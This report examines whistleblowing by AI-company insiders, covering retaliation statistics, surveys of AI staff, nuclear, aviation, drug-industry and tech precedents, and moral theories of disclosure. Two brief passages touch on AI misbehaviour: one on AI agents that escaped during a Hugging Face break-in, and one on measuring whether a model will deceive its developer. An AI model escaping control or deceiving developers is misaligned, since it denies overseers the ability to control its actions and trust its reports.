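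Records made before the dispute began would be the most useful evidence. They could show whether the investigation started before or after the employee's warning, whether the rule was already written down, and what the company did to others who broke it. A written reason at the time of dismissal would also help, because the company could not easily change it later. Korbak says he got none, which makes OpenAI's explanation harder to test but does not prove that it retaliated. At-will employment generally lets American companies dismiss people without giving a written reason.

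The public evidence isn't enough to conclude that OpenAI fired the three researchers for raising concerns. But OpenAI's denials deserve limited weight while it withholds the details. It could let an independent investigator examine the file and publish a conclusion without revealing confidential information.

The publicised cases are not a representative sample of AI insiders who spoke up, so nobody can work out from them how often AI companies retaliate. Most involve OpenAI, which gets more press attention than its rivals and has had several public disputes with its safety staff. Most of the people involved also had savings, reputations or contacts that helped them find an audience. A tester whose manager quietly fixes a problem does not make the news, and neither does one who loses a promotion after complaining or signs a confidential settlement.

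## How common is retaliation, and how much does it silence?

Researchers have better figures on retaliation against other workers than against AI insiders. People who quote these figures often confuse the share of people who reported a problem and say they suffered retaliation, the share who were found by a court or investigator to have suffered it, and the share of witnesses who kept quiet.

### Perceived retaliation, proven retaliation and silence

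In 2024 the Institute of Business Ethics, a British charity, and the Compliance Institute surveyed more than 12,000 employees in 16 countries. A quarter knew of misconduct or illegal activity at work in the past year, according to The Star's *Ethical misconduct at work is not always reported* (2024). *How to build an anti-retaliation culture*, by NAVEX, which sells compliance software, reports that one in three of those employees did not report it because they doubted that their employer would act. Of those who did raise concerns, 46 percent said they suffered retaliation or another personal disadvantage.

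Among 12,000 workers, these rates would give about 3,000 witnesses. Roughly 1,000 of them would have stayed silent and 2,000 would have spoken up, of whom 920, or 46 percent, would report retaliation. Those 920 are fewer than 8 percent of the whole workforce, and nobody has checked whether their accounts are accurate.

The most quoted American figures also rest on perceptions. The Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *The State of Ethics & Compliance in the Workplace* (2021) counts as retaliation whatever employees perceived as such after they reported misconduct. Employees may mistake a harsh but fair review for punishment, or never learn that a manager blocked their promotion. The US rate was 22 percent in 2013 and 44 percent in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), while EBCI Office of Internal Audit and Ethics' *Workplace Retaliation* (2022) gives 79 percent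 for 2020. Retaliation itself is very unlikely to have almost quadrupled in seven years, so changes in the sample or in what people call retaliation probably explain much of the rise.

By January 2025, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative (2025) found that US employees perceived less retaliation than in 2020, but that witnesses had become less likely to report misconduct. If the people who most expect punishment stop reporting, the rate of retaliation among those who still report will fall, so a low rate can be a sign of fear.

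Surveys cannot show how often retaliation is proven. NAVEX notes that the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission received 42,301 charges of retaliation under discrimination law in the 2024 fiscal year, but a charge is only an accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove that a dismissal like Ryan Beiermeister's was retaliation, and think her former colleagues will take this alone as a warning to keep quiet. There seem to be almost no publicly proven cases at frontier developers, partly because so few disputes reach a public ruling.

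Estimates of how many workers stay silent about misconduct vary by workplace. In the 2018 American survey, 31 percent of witnesses did not report what they saw. Ethisphere's *2025 E&C Program Trends & Employee Perceptions* (2025), which draws on 1.2 million responses from staff at 98 companies, puts the share at half. Weil, Costa and Schneider surveyed retail and food-service workers and found that 73.5 percent of those whose employers had broken labour law never complained to anyone, and only 1.4 percent went to a government agency.

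### What happened to people who exposed fraud

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's own management exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17 percent of cases, more than any other group. Of the 27 employee whistleblowers the study looked at closely, 10 hid their identity. Of the 17 whose names became public, 14 lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly changed, which is the source of the often-repeated figure of 82 percent.

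Seventeen people is a very small sample, and it could understate or overstate the harm that usually comes from speaking up. Dyck and colleagues argue that it understates the harm, because people who expected to suffer most would have kept quiet. But the sample also leaves out employees whose managers listened and fixed the problem. It does not establish motive either. In 29 percent of the named cases, the employee sued for wrongful dismissal, and the economists could not tell whether the company had fired these people for complaining internally or they had gone public in revenge for being fired.

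Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, studied a much larger sample, drawn from lawsuits under the False Claims Act. The act lets private citizens sue over fraud against the US government and keep a share of the money recovered, usually 15 to 30 percent. Among 897 employees who had first reported the problem internally, 37 percent said the company had fired them, 16 percent described harassment, and only 20 percent described no retaliation. These are plaintiffs' own accounts, and the sample again misses employees whose employers dealt with the complaint, because they had no reason to sue.

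Their later careers were less bleak. The researchers found 89 of the whistleblowers on a professional networking site. On average, they had found a new job in about a year, and for 52 percent it was at least as good as the old one, though 35 percent had changed industry. People with good careers may be more likely to keep a public profile, so the researchers also used public records to compare up to 1,168 whistleblowers with similar colleagues from the same firms. Even ten years later, the whistleblowers lived in neighbourhoods where the median income was 7 to 9 percent lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year. This measure would miss a pay cut that didn't make someone move.

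### Do protection and money get people to speak?

A few studies go beyond surveys and measure what employees do when they have less to lose by speaking up. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) looked at large increases in unemployment benefits, which soften the financial blow of dismissal. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints, and violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms that showed signs of poor relations between managers and staff. *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, an abstract of the same research, estimates that a law which completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would raise complaints by 36.9 percent. That is an extrapolation, since no such law exists, but it suggests that fear of dismissal alone suppresses roughly one complaint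 for every three that people make.

*Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) found that after North Carolina cut its unemployment insurance by half, the "selectivity" of harassment charges rose by more than 30 percent, meaning that people filed only their stronger complaints.

Legal protection can also work if the penalties are strong enough. Between 1979 and 1994, many US states began to forbid employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for injuries. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) attributes 14 percent of the fall in fatal injury rates over that period to this change. An earlier version (2022) reports that statutory protections improved safety only where employers faced strong enough penalties. California's $10,000 fine for retaliation is probably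 too small to deter a frontier developer by itself.

Rewards seem to help as well. In health care, where fraud often cheats the government and informants can claim a share of the money, employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in Dyck and colleagues' sample, compared with 14 percent in industries without such rewards. Dey and colleagues found that whistleblowers filed 6.9 percent more lawsuits in parts of the United States where court decisions had made rewards more generous. A larger share of cases ended in settlement, and employees were no less likely to report internally first, although critics had predicted many baseless claims from people who bypassed their managers. According to Chicago Booth's *Do whistleblowing laws work?*, the awards that Congress created in 2010 for reports to the SEC cut the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12 to 22 percent.

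None of this applies easily to AI. An award is a share of the money a government recovers, and the government recovers nothing if a dangerous model breaks no law. The amounts are also small by the industry's standards. Dey and colleagues put the average expected reward at about $140,000, which is three months' total pay for a typical Anthropic engineer. Most of the lawsuits never reached a settlement.

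### Surveys of AI staff

The most striking figure on AI workers, though one of the least reliable, comes from a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, October 2026) reported that 82 percent of the AI workers surveyed said they had kept quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking felt professionally risky. As reasons, 42 percent cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40 percent cited fear of losing equity.

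The survey covered "AI workers", a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers, and the marketing firm behind it benefits from headlines. The question also counts anyone who has kept quiet even once. Suppose an employee has a two in three chance of voicing each concern, about the rate in general workplace surveys. After four concerns, the chance that they have kept quiet at least once is 1 − (2/3)⁴, or about 80 percent. The survey result is therefore compatible with AI workers being no more reluctant to speak up than other workers.

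AIWI has better access to insiders at frontier AI companies but has published no comparable figures. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on its interviews with current and former insiders, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employers' reporting systems. One said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire about them directly", which suggests that some staff think even asking about the procedure would draw attention to them. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity probably trust their employers less than most staff do.

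A larger survey may eventually give rates, but no results were public as of early December 2026. AIWI designed it with Coventry University for employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It is anonymous, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI uses targeted recruitment, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer and discards contradictory responses. Contented employees have little reason to spend fifteen minutes on the survey. The most frightened may not dare to respond, especially if they notice that the survey page promises "no metadata collection" but also explains that AIWI monitors metadata to detect fake responses.

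### Why staff stay quiet

The fear of a blacklist makes sense in a field where so few companies train frontier models. Even without an actual list, a hiring manager can ask a friend at the candidate's last employer for an informal reference, and the candidate may never learn what the friend said. Researchers also tend to know one another from university or earlier jobs, so accusing a company often means accusing friends. Dyck and colleagues cite a law firm that warns prospective whistleblower clients to expect co-workers to distance themselves and retaliate.

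The closest evidence on employees whose right to stay in the country depends on their job comes from very different workplaces. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* links workers being deterred from complaining to worse workplace safety. An engineer with a sponsored visa has more money and better lawyers than most immigrant workers, so the effect may be weaker at AI companies.

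Many people also expect, with some reason, that speaking up will achieve nothing. In the False Claims Act lawsuits, employees said that 60 percent of their internal complaints got no response and only 6 percent led to an internal investigation. Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, note that employees are often unaware of regulators' whistleblower programmes or unsure that anyone would investigate. Senior people stay silent too. EY's *Global Integrity Report* found that 43 percent of board members had kept a concern about misconduct to themselves in the previous two years, compared with 19 percent of employees.

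Contracts can silence people even when no court would enforce them. The best evidence concerns non-compete clauses, which forbid employees to join a rival. Evan Starr, J. J. Prescott and Norman Bishara analysed a survey of about 11,500 American workers in *The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (2020). Workers with such clauses were less likely to move to a competitor, even in states that do not enforce them, and often gave the clause as a reason for turning down an offer. Those who expected a lawsuit were more likely to give this reason. This was a survey, not an experiment, so workers who sign non-competes may differ in other ways from those who don't.

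A non-disparagement clause could plausibly have a stronger effect than a non-compete. Employees usually lose nothing by obeying a void ban on criticism, and they avoid a fight, while obeying a void non-compete means giving up a better job. Learning that a clause is void would free some employees to speak, but not those who, like Beth Barnes, obey it to protect a reputation for keeping promises.

### Does a strong job market protect AI researchers?

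Dahl and Knepper's findings imply that people with good alternatives are more willing to complain, and few workers have better alternatives than AI researchers. William Saunders and Leopold Aschenbrenner both found good work after leaving OpenAI. AIWI followed six named insiders from AI and other technology companies, and three of them went on to found organisations. One still works for the company he criticised. Another, Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla, won his two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation but remains unemployed. AIWI chose these six from more than 70 cases, so we can't infer much about the average whistleblower from these proportions.

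A researcher who can always find well-paid work may still not find it at another frontier developer. If two or three companies are wary of hiring a known critic, that person can move to a bank or a university but will no longer see unreleased models, a loss to someone who cares about the models' safety. Plentiful jobs also make it easier to leave without saying anything. Dyck and colleagues drew this lesson from Enron, where they thought employees could best protect their reputations by changing jobs quickly and not blowing the whistle.

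Open criticism by current employees is better evidence that fear of retaliation has limits. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July 2026 petition for slower development, and International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence policy. But signing a petition about the whole industry with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than revealing that one's own team skipped a test. More pointed criticism still tends to come from people who have left. WBHP's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026), for example, covers an essay by David Robinson, a former OpenAI safety worker, that attacks the company's culture.

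The people who speak openly may also be the ones with the least to fear. Among the financial analysts in Dyck and colleagues' study, half of those who exposed a fraud already held an "All Star" ranking, compared with about 10 percent of other analysts covering the same companies. The analysts who exposed fraud suffered little for it, and were less likely than their peers to be demoted over the next two years. A well-known AI researcher with savings is in a similar position, but a recent recruit with unvested shares and a sponsored visa has more to lose, so the experience of famous colleagues is a poor guide to the recruit's own risk.

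## What do other industries' whistleblowers show?

Federal law has prohibited retaliation against whistleblowers at American nuclear plants since 1978, and workers can report to a regulator that can shut the plant down. Nuclear power is therefore a good test of how much such protection helps.

### Nuclear power

The nuclear industry's whistleblower law is section 5851 of title 42 of the US Code, which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) reproduces in *Energy Reorganization Act (ERA)*. An employer may not punish a worker who tells it about a suspected breach of nuclear safety law, refuses to take part in one, or testifies about one. The law covers contractors and subcontractors, whom California's SB 53 leaves out. Workers have 180 days to complain to OSHA, the part of the Department of Labor that handles retaliation complaints, and can go to federal court if the department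 has not decided within a year. Those who win get their job back, with lost pay and legal costs.

The law mostly protects reports of violations, which leaves many AI insiders unprotected. This limit matters much less at a nuclear plant, because its licence and the regulations cover almost everything that affects safety, down to how much heat a cooling pool may hold.

Workers can also go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Allegations*, a review board decides whether to drop the concern, refer it to the plant, inspect or investigate. The agency aims to finish simple cases within six months and tells the person who reported the concern its conclusions. It can penalise a plant for retaliation, but it can't give anyone their job back, and it has to reveal the worker's name to investigate a retaliation complaint.

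The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received 261 allegations in 2024. Over five years it confirmed about 22 percent of the concerns about reactors, according to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report*. By April 2025 it had not confirmed any of the retaliation complaints made in 2024, though most of those that warranted investigation were still open. The agency treats the number of allegations as a sign of how staff feel about speaking up. It received 21 about the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 2024, up from four the year before, and confirmed that fear of raising concerns had spread in the plant's operations department.

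George Galatis's case shows how badly the same system could fail. In March 1992, Galatis, an engineer at Northeast Utilities, was ordering a part for the pool that held used fuel at the Millstone 1 reactor in Connecticut. Time's *Nuclear Warriors* recounts that he found the plant was putting 23 million BTUs of heat into a pool whose safety analysis covered only 8 million. During refuelling, operators moved all the reactor's fuel into the pool, though the rules allowed only a third. They sometimes started 65 hours after shutdown instead of waiting the required 250. Christianity Today's *A Cry in the Nuclear Wilderness* reports that these shortcuts saved two weeks of downtime at $500,000 a day, or about $7 million each time.

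Galatis wrote a memo in June 1992, and the company took no action on it for three months. He went to the NRC in 1994. According to Time, an NRC investigator then discussed his allegations with the company, a breach of confidentiality that the agency called "inadvertent", and Galatis found that NRC officials had known about the practice since at least 1987. In 1995 he asked the agency to refuse the company a licence amendment permitting the practice. The agency replied that his request was outside the scope of the relevant rules, and it granted the amendment two weeks later. Its inspector general told Time that the agency had "completely failed".

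After the inspector general's findings and a Time cover story in March 1996, the NRC became much stricter. By August all three Millstone reactors had shut down, and the agency would not let them restart until they complied with their licences. It later fined the company $2.1 million, the largest penalty it had ever proposed. Repairs cost at least $1 billion, and Millstone 1 never reopened.

Galatis's colleagues spread rumours that he was an alcoholic and left the table when he sat down to lunch. He took a severance agreement in 1996 and trained to be a pastor. Donald Del Core, a technician the company fired in 1991 after he raised concerns, applied for more than 250 jobs and never worked in the nuclear industry again.

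The NRC eventually concluded that Millstone 1 could safely move all its fuel into the pool (NRC press release, 1999). Galatis was right that the company had broken its licence, but the danger may have been smaller than he feared. He did not need to prove that the pool would boil, because the company had a legal duty to do the analysis first. An AI researcher who reports dangerous but lawful conduct can't point to such a duty and has to persuade people of the danger itself.

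The part of the case most useful for AI may be how the NRC tried to repair the plant's culture. Its *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996) made the company hire an outside group, approved by the NRC, before any reactor could restart. The group had free access to the site, surveyed staff, and reported to the company and the NRC at the same time. If a worker would not take a concern to either, the group had to pass it to the NRC. Anthropic and OpenAI now have outside evaluators on their premises too, but only by invitation.

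The NRC lifted the order in 1999. Millstone workers had made an average of 42 allegations a year before the order, and the NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* shows between one and three a year from 2022 to 2025. One of the reactors has closed, and workers can also make fewer allegations because they are afraid, but the fall is so large that a healthier workplace probably explains part of it.

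### Confidential reporting in aviation

On December 1, 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain near Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes how the accident led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in April 1976.

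The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but had NASA run it, because pilots would be unlikely to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the authorities about hazards and put the most useful reports in a public database. NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and it receives more in an average day than the NRC does in a year. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

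Reporting earns a limited immunity, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out. The FAA will not use a report as evidence in an enforcement case unless it concerns a crime or an accident. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record it, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if all of these are true:

1. The violation was inadvertent.
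2. It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
3. The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
4. The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days.

The system is good for reporting errors but much less useful for exposing an employer. The FAA can reassure a pilot who flew at the wrong altitude by promising not to penalize them, but that promise doesn't protect a mechanic from an airline whose manager ordered them to skip an inspection. NASA also deletes details that identify the other parties in a report, so it can warn the industry about a hazard but can't hold one company to account. Only 260 of the 8,846 reports it received in February 2026 came from mechanics.

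### AIR21 and the Boeing whistleblowers

A separate aviation statute, AIR21, covers complaints against employers. Congress passed it in 2000 to forbid retaliation against workers who tell their employer or the federal government about a suspected violation of aviation safety law. The law originally covered airlines and their contractors, and Congress extended it to aircraft manufacturers and their suppliers in December 2020. Workers have only 90 days to file a retaliation complaint with OSHA, which investigates the retaliation while the FAA investigates the safety problem.

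John Barnett, a quality manager at Boeing's 787 factory in South Carolina, said he had seen metal shavings that could have cut nearby flight-control wiring, and had found faults in up to a quarter of the 787's oxygen systems. His family's lawsuit alleged that supervisors ignored and then harassed him, according to Newsday's *Family of Boeing whistleblower settles lawsuit with aircraft maker over his death*. He left in 2017 and filed an AIR21 complaint that year.

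The statute gives the Department of Labor 60 days to investigate such a complaint, but OSHA took until 2020 and found no violation. In a statement to Fortune (2024), Boeing cited that finding and said its engineers had determined that the problems Barnett raised did not affect safety. Barnett continued his case. He killed himself in March 2024, seven years after he left Boeing, while he was still giving evidence. Boeing agreed to pay his family at least $50,000 to settle a wrongful-death suit, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing to Pay $50,000 Over Suicide of Quality Inspector* (2025).

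The Boeing case shows that a worker can have a specific statute, a specialist regulator and physical evidence and still spend seven years without a final decision. Unlike the nuclear law, AIR21 does not let a worker move a stalled case to federal court. Outsiders cannot infer from the settlement that Boeing retaliated.

Another Boeing case has a closer parallel in AI. *Boeing's autonomous air taxi subsidiary faces a whistleblower lawsuit* (Popa, 2026) describes allegations that Wisk Aero cut its software testing to meet a deadline and then fired the manager who reported it internally. In 2024, employees made a similar complaint about OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o. The FAA requires Wisk's tests, but OpenAI had only made a voluntary pledge to test.

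### Paying insiders in the drug industry

Drug makers' employees can sometimes become rich by reporting fraud. A lawsuit under the False Claims Act, which pays the employee a share of the public money recovered, works like this:

1. The employee's lawyer files the lawsuit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department.
2. The department investigates, which can take years, and decides whether to take over the case.
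3. A company that loses can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim.
4. The employee receives 15 to 25 percent if the department took over the case, and 25 to 30 percent if it did not.

Dinesh Thakur was a director at Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs. In 2004 his manager asked him to check the data Ranbaxy had sent to regulators, and he found that the company had invented test results for many of its medicines. He resigned in 2005, wrote to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) under a false name, and sued the company in 2007. In May 2013 a Ranbaxy subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies, and the company agreed to pay $500 million.

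Of that sum, $150 million was a criminal penalty, and Thakur received none of it. The other $350 million settled the civil claims, with about $232 million going to the federal government and the rest to the states. After waiting eight years, Thakur received about $48.6 million, or 21 percent of the federal share. During those years the FDA barred more than 30 of Ranbaxy's drugs from the United States, but it also let the company launch a generic version of Lipitor, one of the world's best-selling medicines.

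The False Claims Act applies only if the company took public money, which AI developers increasingly do. Suppose a developer lies about a safety test to win a federal contract, the government pays $20 million for a model it would not otherwise have bought, and a court treats the whole sum as the government's loss. The company could owe three times that, or $60 million, and an employee with a 20 percent share would get $12 million. The lie would have to be important to the government's decision to pay, so an employee could not use the Act simply because a model was dangerous.

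Where no public money is involved, the nearest equivalent is to give the whistleblower a share of the fine. Congress created such a scheme for car safety in 2015. Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer, told American regulators that Hyundai and its affiliate Kia had been too slow to recall cars with faulty engines. In 2021 he received more than $24 million, about 30 percent of the $81 million that the regulator had collected in penalties.

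The same scheme would pay little under today's AI laws. The largest fine under SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 percent share would be $300,000, or about six months' median pay for an engineer at Anthropic. A danger that breaks no law brings no fine, so a whistleblower would get nothing for reporting it. A government could instead pay a fixed award from a public fund whenever its experts confirmed a serious danger. The award would then depend on the danger rather than on a fine, but the experts would need to be able to recognize exaggerated warnings from people who wanted the money.

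### Technology companies before generative AI

Four insiders at technology companies became well known between 2020 and 2022, before most of the public had heard of generative AI.

| Insider | Evidence | Channel | Protection | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | A research paper on the risks of large language models | Internal objections, then social media and the press | Little, since she alleged no clear breach of law | Lost her job; published the paper; founded a research institute |
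| Sophie Zhang, Facebook, 2020 | Her own investigations of fake accounts run for politicians | Managers, an internal memo, later the press and Parliament in the UK | Little, since the manipulation broke few clear laws | Fired; Facebook removed some networks after long delays |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook, 2021 | Tens of thousands of pages of internal documents | SEC, Congress, the press | Covered for reports to the SEC, but not to the press | Facebook paused a version of Instagram for children; states later sued |
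| Peiter Zatko, Twitter, 2022 | A long complaint with internal records, and his authority as head of security | SEC, other federal agencies, Congress | Covered for reports to the SEC | Elon Musk cited the complaint in trying to abandon his purchase of Twitter |

Haugen had the most influence, mainly because of her documents. In them, Facebook's own researchers had written that Instagram made many teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies feel worse, so readers did not have to trust Haugen's judgement or memory, and Facebook could dispute only what the research meant. Her lawyers at Whistleblower Aid also filed her complaints with the SEC before she appeared in public.

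Zhang had good evidence too. She had found that staff of Honduras's president were running fake accounts to make him look popular, and Facebook took nearly a year to remove the accounts. But her evidence was harder for outsiders to use, because no American regulator was responsible for keeping Honduran politics honest. Facebook said it had fired her for poor performance. She turned down about $64,000 in severance pay because she would have had to sign a non-disparagement agreement to receive it.

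Zatko could point to a duty Twitter had taken on in 2011, when it promised the Federal Trade Commission that it would protect users' data properly. He alleged that Twitter had broken that promise and misled investors. Twitter said it had fired him for poor performance and called his account inaccurate. According to The Wall Street Journal, he had also signed a settlement worth about $7 million, with a confidentiality clause that still allowed him to speak to Congress and file government complaints. The clause therefore didn't stop him from giving his evidence to people who could act on it.

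Gebru's case most resembles current disputes over AI, though it is the least like whistleblowing in the strict sense. Google asked her to withdraw a paper, most of which relied on public research, or remove the names of Google employees from it. She replied with conditions for agreeing. Google treated her reply as a resignation, but she said the company had fired her. More than 2,000 Google employees signed a protest, but no authority was responsible for deciding whether the company had suppressed a valid warning.

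### Meta's case against Sarah Wynn-Williams

Sarah Wynn-Williams worked on public policy at Facebook until the company dismissed her in 2017. Facebook said she had performed poorly and behaved badly towards colleagues, while she said it had retaliated against her for reporting sexual harassment. Her severance agreement contained a non-disparagement clause and required disputes to go to private arbitration.

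Her memoir, *Careless People*, came out on March 11, 2025. Meta, as the company is now called, went to an emergency arbitrator, who ruled the next day that Meta would probably succeed in showing she had broken the agreement. The arbitrator told her to stop promoting the book and making disparaging statements until a full hearing. The arbitrator did not decide whether the book was true, and its truth makes no difference under a non-disparagement clause.

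The order did not bind her publisher, which had not signed the agreement, and the book became a bestseller. She testified to a Senate subcommittee in April. But a British member of Parliament, Louise Haigh, said in September 2025 that Wynn-Williams faced a penalty of $50,000 for each breach and was close to bankruptcy. Meta said it had not made her pay anything under the agreement.

The case weakens Beth Barnes and Jacob Hilton's argument about OpenAI that suing a critic would do a company more harm than good. Meta's action brought the book a great deal of publicity, but it also kept the author from talking about the book, and other employees who had signed similar agreements could see how quickly an arbitrator might act.

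### How AI compares

In these cases, insiders achieved the most when they could take documents to a competent regulator and show that the company had broken a specific duty. Rewards helped people endure the long wait. The AI industry now has some competent regulators, specific duties and whistleblower rewards, but far fewer than the older industries.

The NRC's engineers could understand Galatis's complaint, even though the agency handled it badly for years. The EU's AI Office has experts and can fine companies. California's attorney general can receive warnings but has no clear power to act on a danger that doesn't break the law. Evaluators such as METR probably understand frontier models better than the AI Office or the attorney general does, but they can't order a company to do anything.

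Developers' legal duties are improving faster, since SB 53 now requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. Unlike nuclear plant operators, though, AI companies write the standards they are held to. Nobody yet knows enough to set an AI equivalent of the 8 million BTUs in Millstone's safety analysis. Reactor engineers could calculate how much heat the fuel would produce, but AI researchers still disagree about how to measure whether a model will deceive its developer.

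AI developers keep test results, chat logs and records of what their models did, so there is plenty of evidence, but getting it out safely is harder. Galatis found the crucial proof in operators' logs that he could request from a document room, but an AI employee who opens files outside their own project may leave a record of doing so.

A confidential system for reporting errors would be easier to copy. After the Hugging Face break-in, engineers at every developer could have used an account of how the agents escaped and the near misses that preceded the escape, just as TWA's pilots could have used the other airline's warning. An independent body could collect such reports and remove the names. But AI engineers have no licences for a regulator to protect, so their employers would have to promise not to punish them. There are also so few frontier developers that readers might guess which company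 a report came from, even after careful editing.

Delays like those in older industries would be a bigger problem in AI. Galatis waited about four years for the reactors to shut down, and Thakur waited eight for a settlement. A reactor or a drug factory is usually still operating when the authorities reach a decision. By then, a frontier developer may have replaced the model several times, and if it has published the weights, a regulator can no longer recall them.

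## When is disclosing AI risk morally justified?

A disclosure can be right even though no law protects it, and a lawful one can be wrong. The best-known moral test comes from the philosopher Richard De George, who proposed it in 1981 while writing about the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could rupture and burn when another car hit it from behind. He wanted to know when engineers who learn of such a defect may tell the public, and when they must. Lee (2006), in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces his wording, which comes to this:

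1. The product will do "serious and considerable" harm.
2. The employee has told their superiors about the concern.
3. If the immediate superiors did nothing satisfactory, the employee has exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.
4. The employee has "documented evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer" that they are right and the company is wrong.
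5. There is "strong evidence" that going public will in fact prevent the harm.

The first three conditions make going public permissible, and all five together make it a duty. An employee who meets only the first three does nothing wrong by keeping quiet. De George did not think morality required engineers to be heroes, and giving up a career for a warning that nobody will believe or that will change nothing would be heroic.

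De George later relaxed the test. According to *The De George Criteria*, a summary of his 1990 version, a "substantial threat" of harm is enough, and the fifth condition requires only a reasonable chance of success. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?* gives a version that also covers harm from a company's policies. The later wording suits AI much better, because hardly anyone can show before a release that a model *will* hurt people.

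### Complicity instead of prevention

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that real cases contradict this theory with "a flood of exceptions". If the duty is to prevent harm, it demands a strangely large sacrifice, since we usually expect bystanders to help only when they would sacrifice little. Some whistleblowers also reveal wrongs that hurt nobody in the ordinary sense, and many fail to prevent the harm they warn about.

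Davis tested his theory on Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets. Boisjoly had opposed the launch of *Challenger* the night before it broke apart in 1986, and he later told a presidential commission how managers had overruled the engineers. His testimony came too late to save the seven astronauts, but if he had kept quiet, he would have helped his employer leave a false record.

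Davis concluded that a whistleblower's obligation comes "from complicity in wrongdoing rather than from the ability to prevent harm" (quoted in Oxford University Press' *Whistleblowing*). On his theory, employees must reveal what they know if they learned it through work they took on voluntarily, their organisation is doing something seriously wrong, and their work will contribute to that wrong unless they speak. They must have good grounds for believing this, and it must be true. They do not have to show that speaking will succeed.

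De George's defenders can fairly answer part of this by noting that he offered his conditions as sufficient to justify going public, but not necessary, so a justified disclosure that fails them does not refute him. Boisjoly's testimony could also have helped prevent the next accident.

Davis's theory has its own problem with people who leave. According to CIO Wiki's summary of his 2003 version, nobody can blow the whistle on a company after leaving it. That would exclude William Saunders, who testified to the Senate months after he left OpenAI. The theory also seems to let employees avoid blowing the whistle simply by quitting silently, which ends their contribution but leaves the danger unchanged.

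### Loyalty and promises

For Bok, whistleblowing combines dissent, a breach of loyalty and an accusation, and each puts a different demand on the whistleblower. Whistleblowers dissent by claiming to see something their colleagues have missed or ignored, so they should get the facts right. Because they act against their own team, they should first try to fix the problem inside it, if there is time. They also accuse particular people, whom they should treat fairly.

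She also thought the threat should be present or imminent. An engineer can sound an alarm about a rapid-transit system that will soon endanger its passengers, but not about possible problems in one still being designed. By that standard, a warning about a model due for release next month qualifies, while a fear about models five years away contributes to a public debate. The limit is less convincing when a danger takes years to fix.

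Ronald Duska rejected the second of Bok's elements, arguing that a company "is not the sort of thing to which one can owe loyalty", according to Oxford University Press. In his view, loyalty belongs to relationships in which people make sacrifices for one another, and a business keeps its staff only while they are useful to it. At-will employment is good evidence for this view. The philosopher Robert Larmer replied that an employee can be loyal to a company that isn't loyal in return, and that stopping it from doing wrong may be the loyal thing to do. Both philosophers allow for loyalty to colleagues, and many AI researchers would feel they were betraying their colleagues rather than the company.

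Even if Duska is right, an employee who signed a confidentiality agreement made a promise, and people can be obliged to keep a promise to someone they feel no loyalty towards. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, asks whether whistleblowing is a "pro tanto" wrong, meaning there is a real moral reason against it which stronger reasons may outweigh. Breaking a promise made freely, knowingly and for good pay is an obvious candidate for such a wrong. Beth Barnes took her promise to OpenAI seriously for this kind of reason.

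But some promises to stay silent carry more moral weight than others. An ordinary NDA signed on joining carries considerable weight, because applicants can refuse the job and some of the secrets it protects deserve protection. OpenAI's old exit agreement carried very little, because the company got departing employees to sign it by threatening their vested equity. Google DeepMind's lifetime clause falls somewhere in between, because staff accepted it freely but without knowing what they were agreeing not to criticise.

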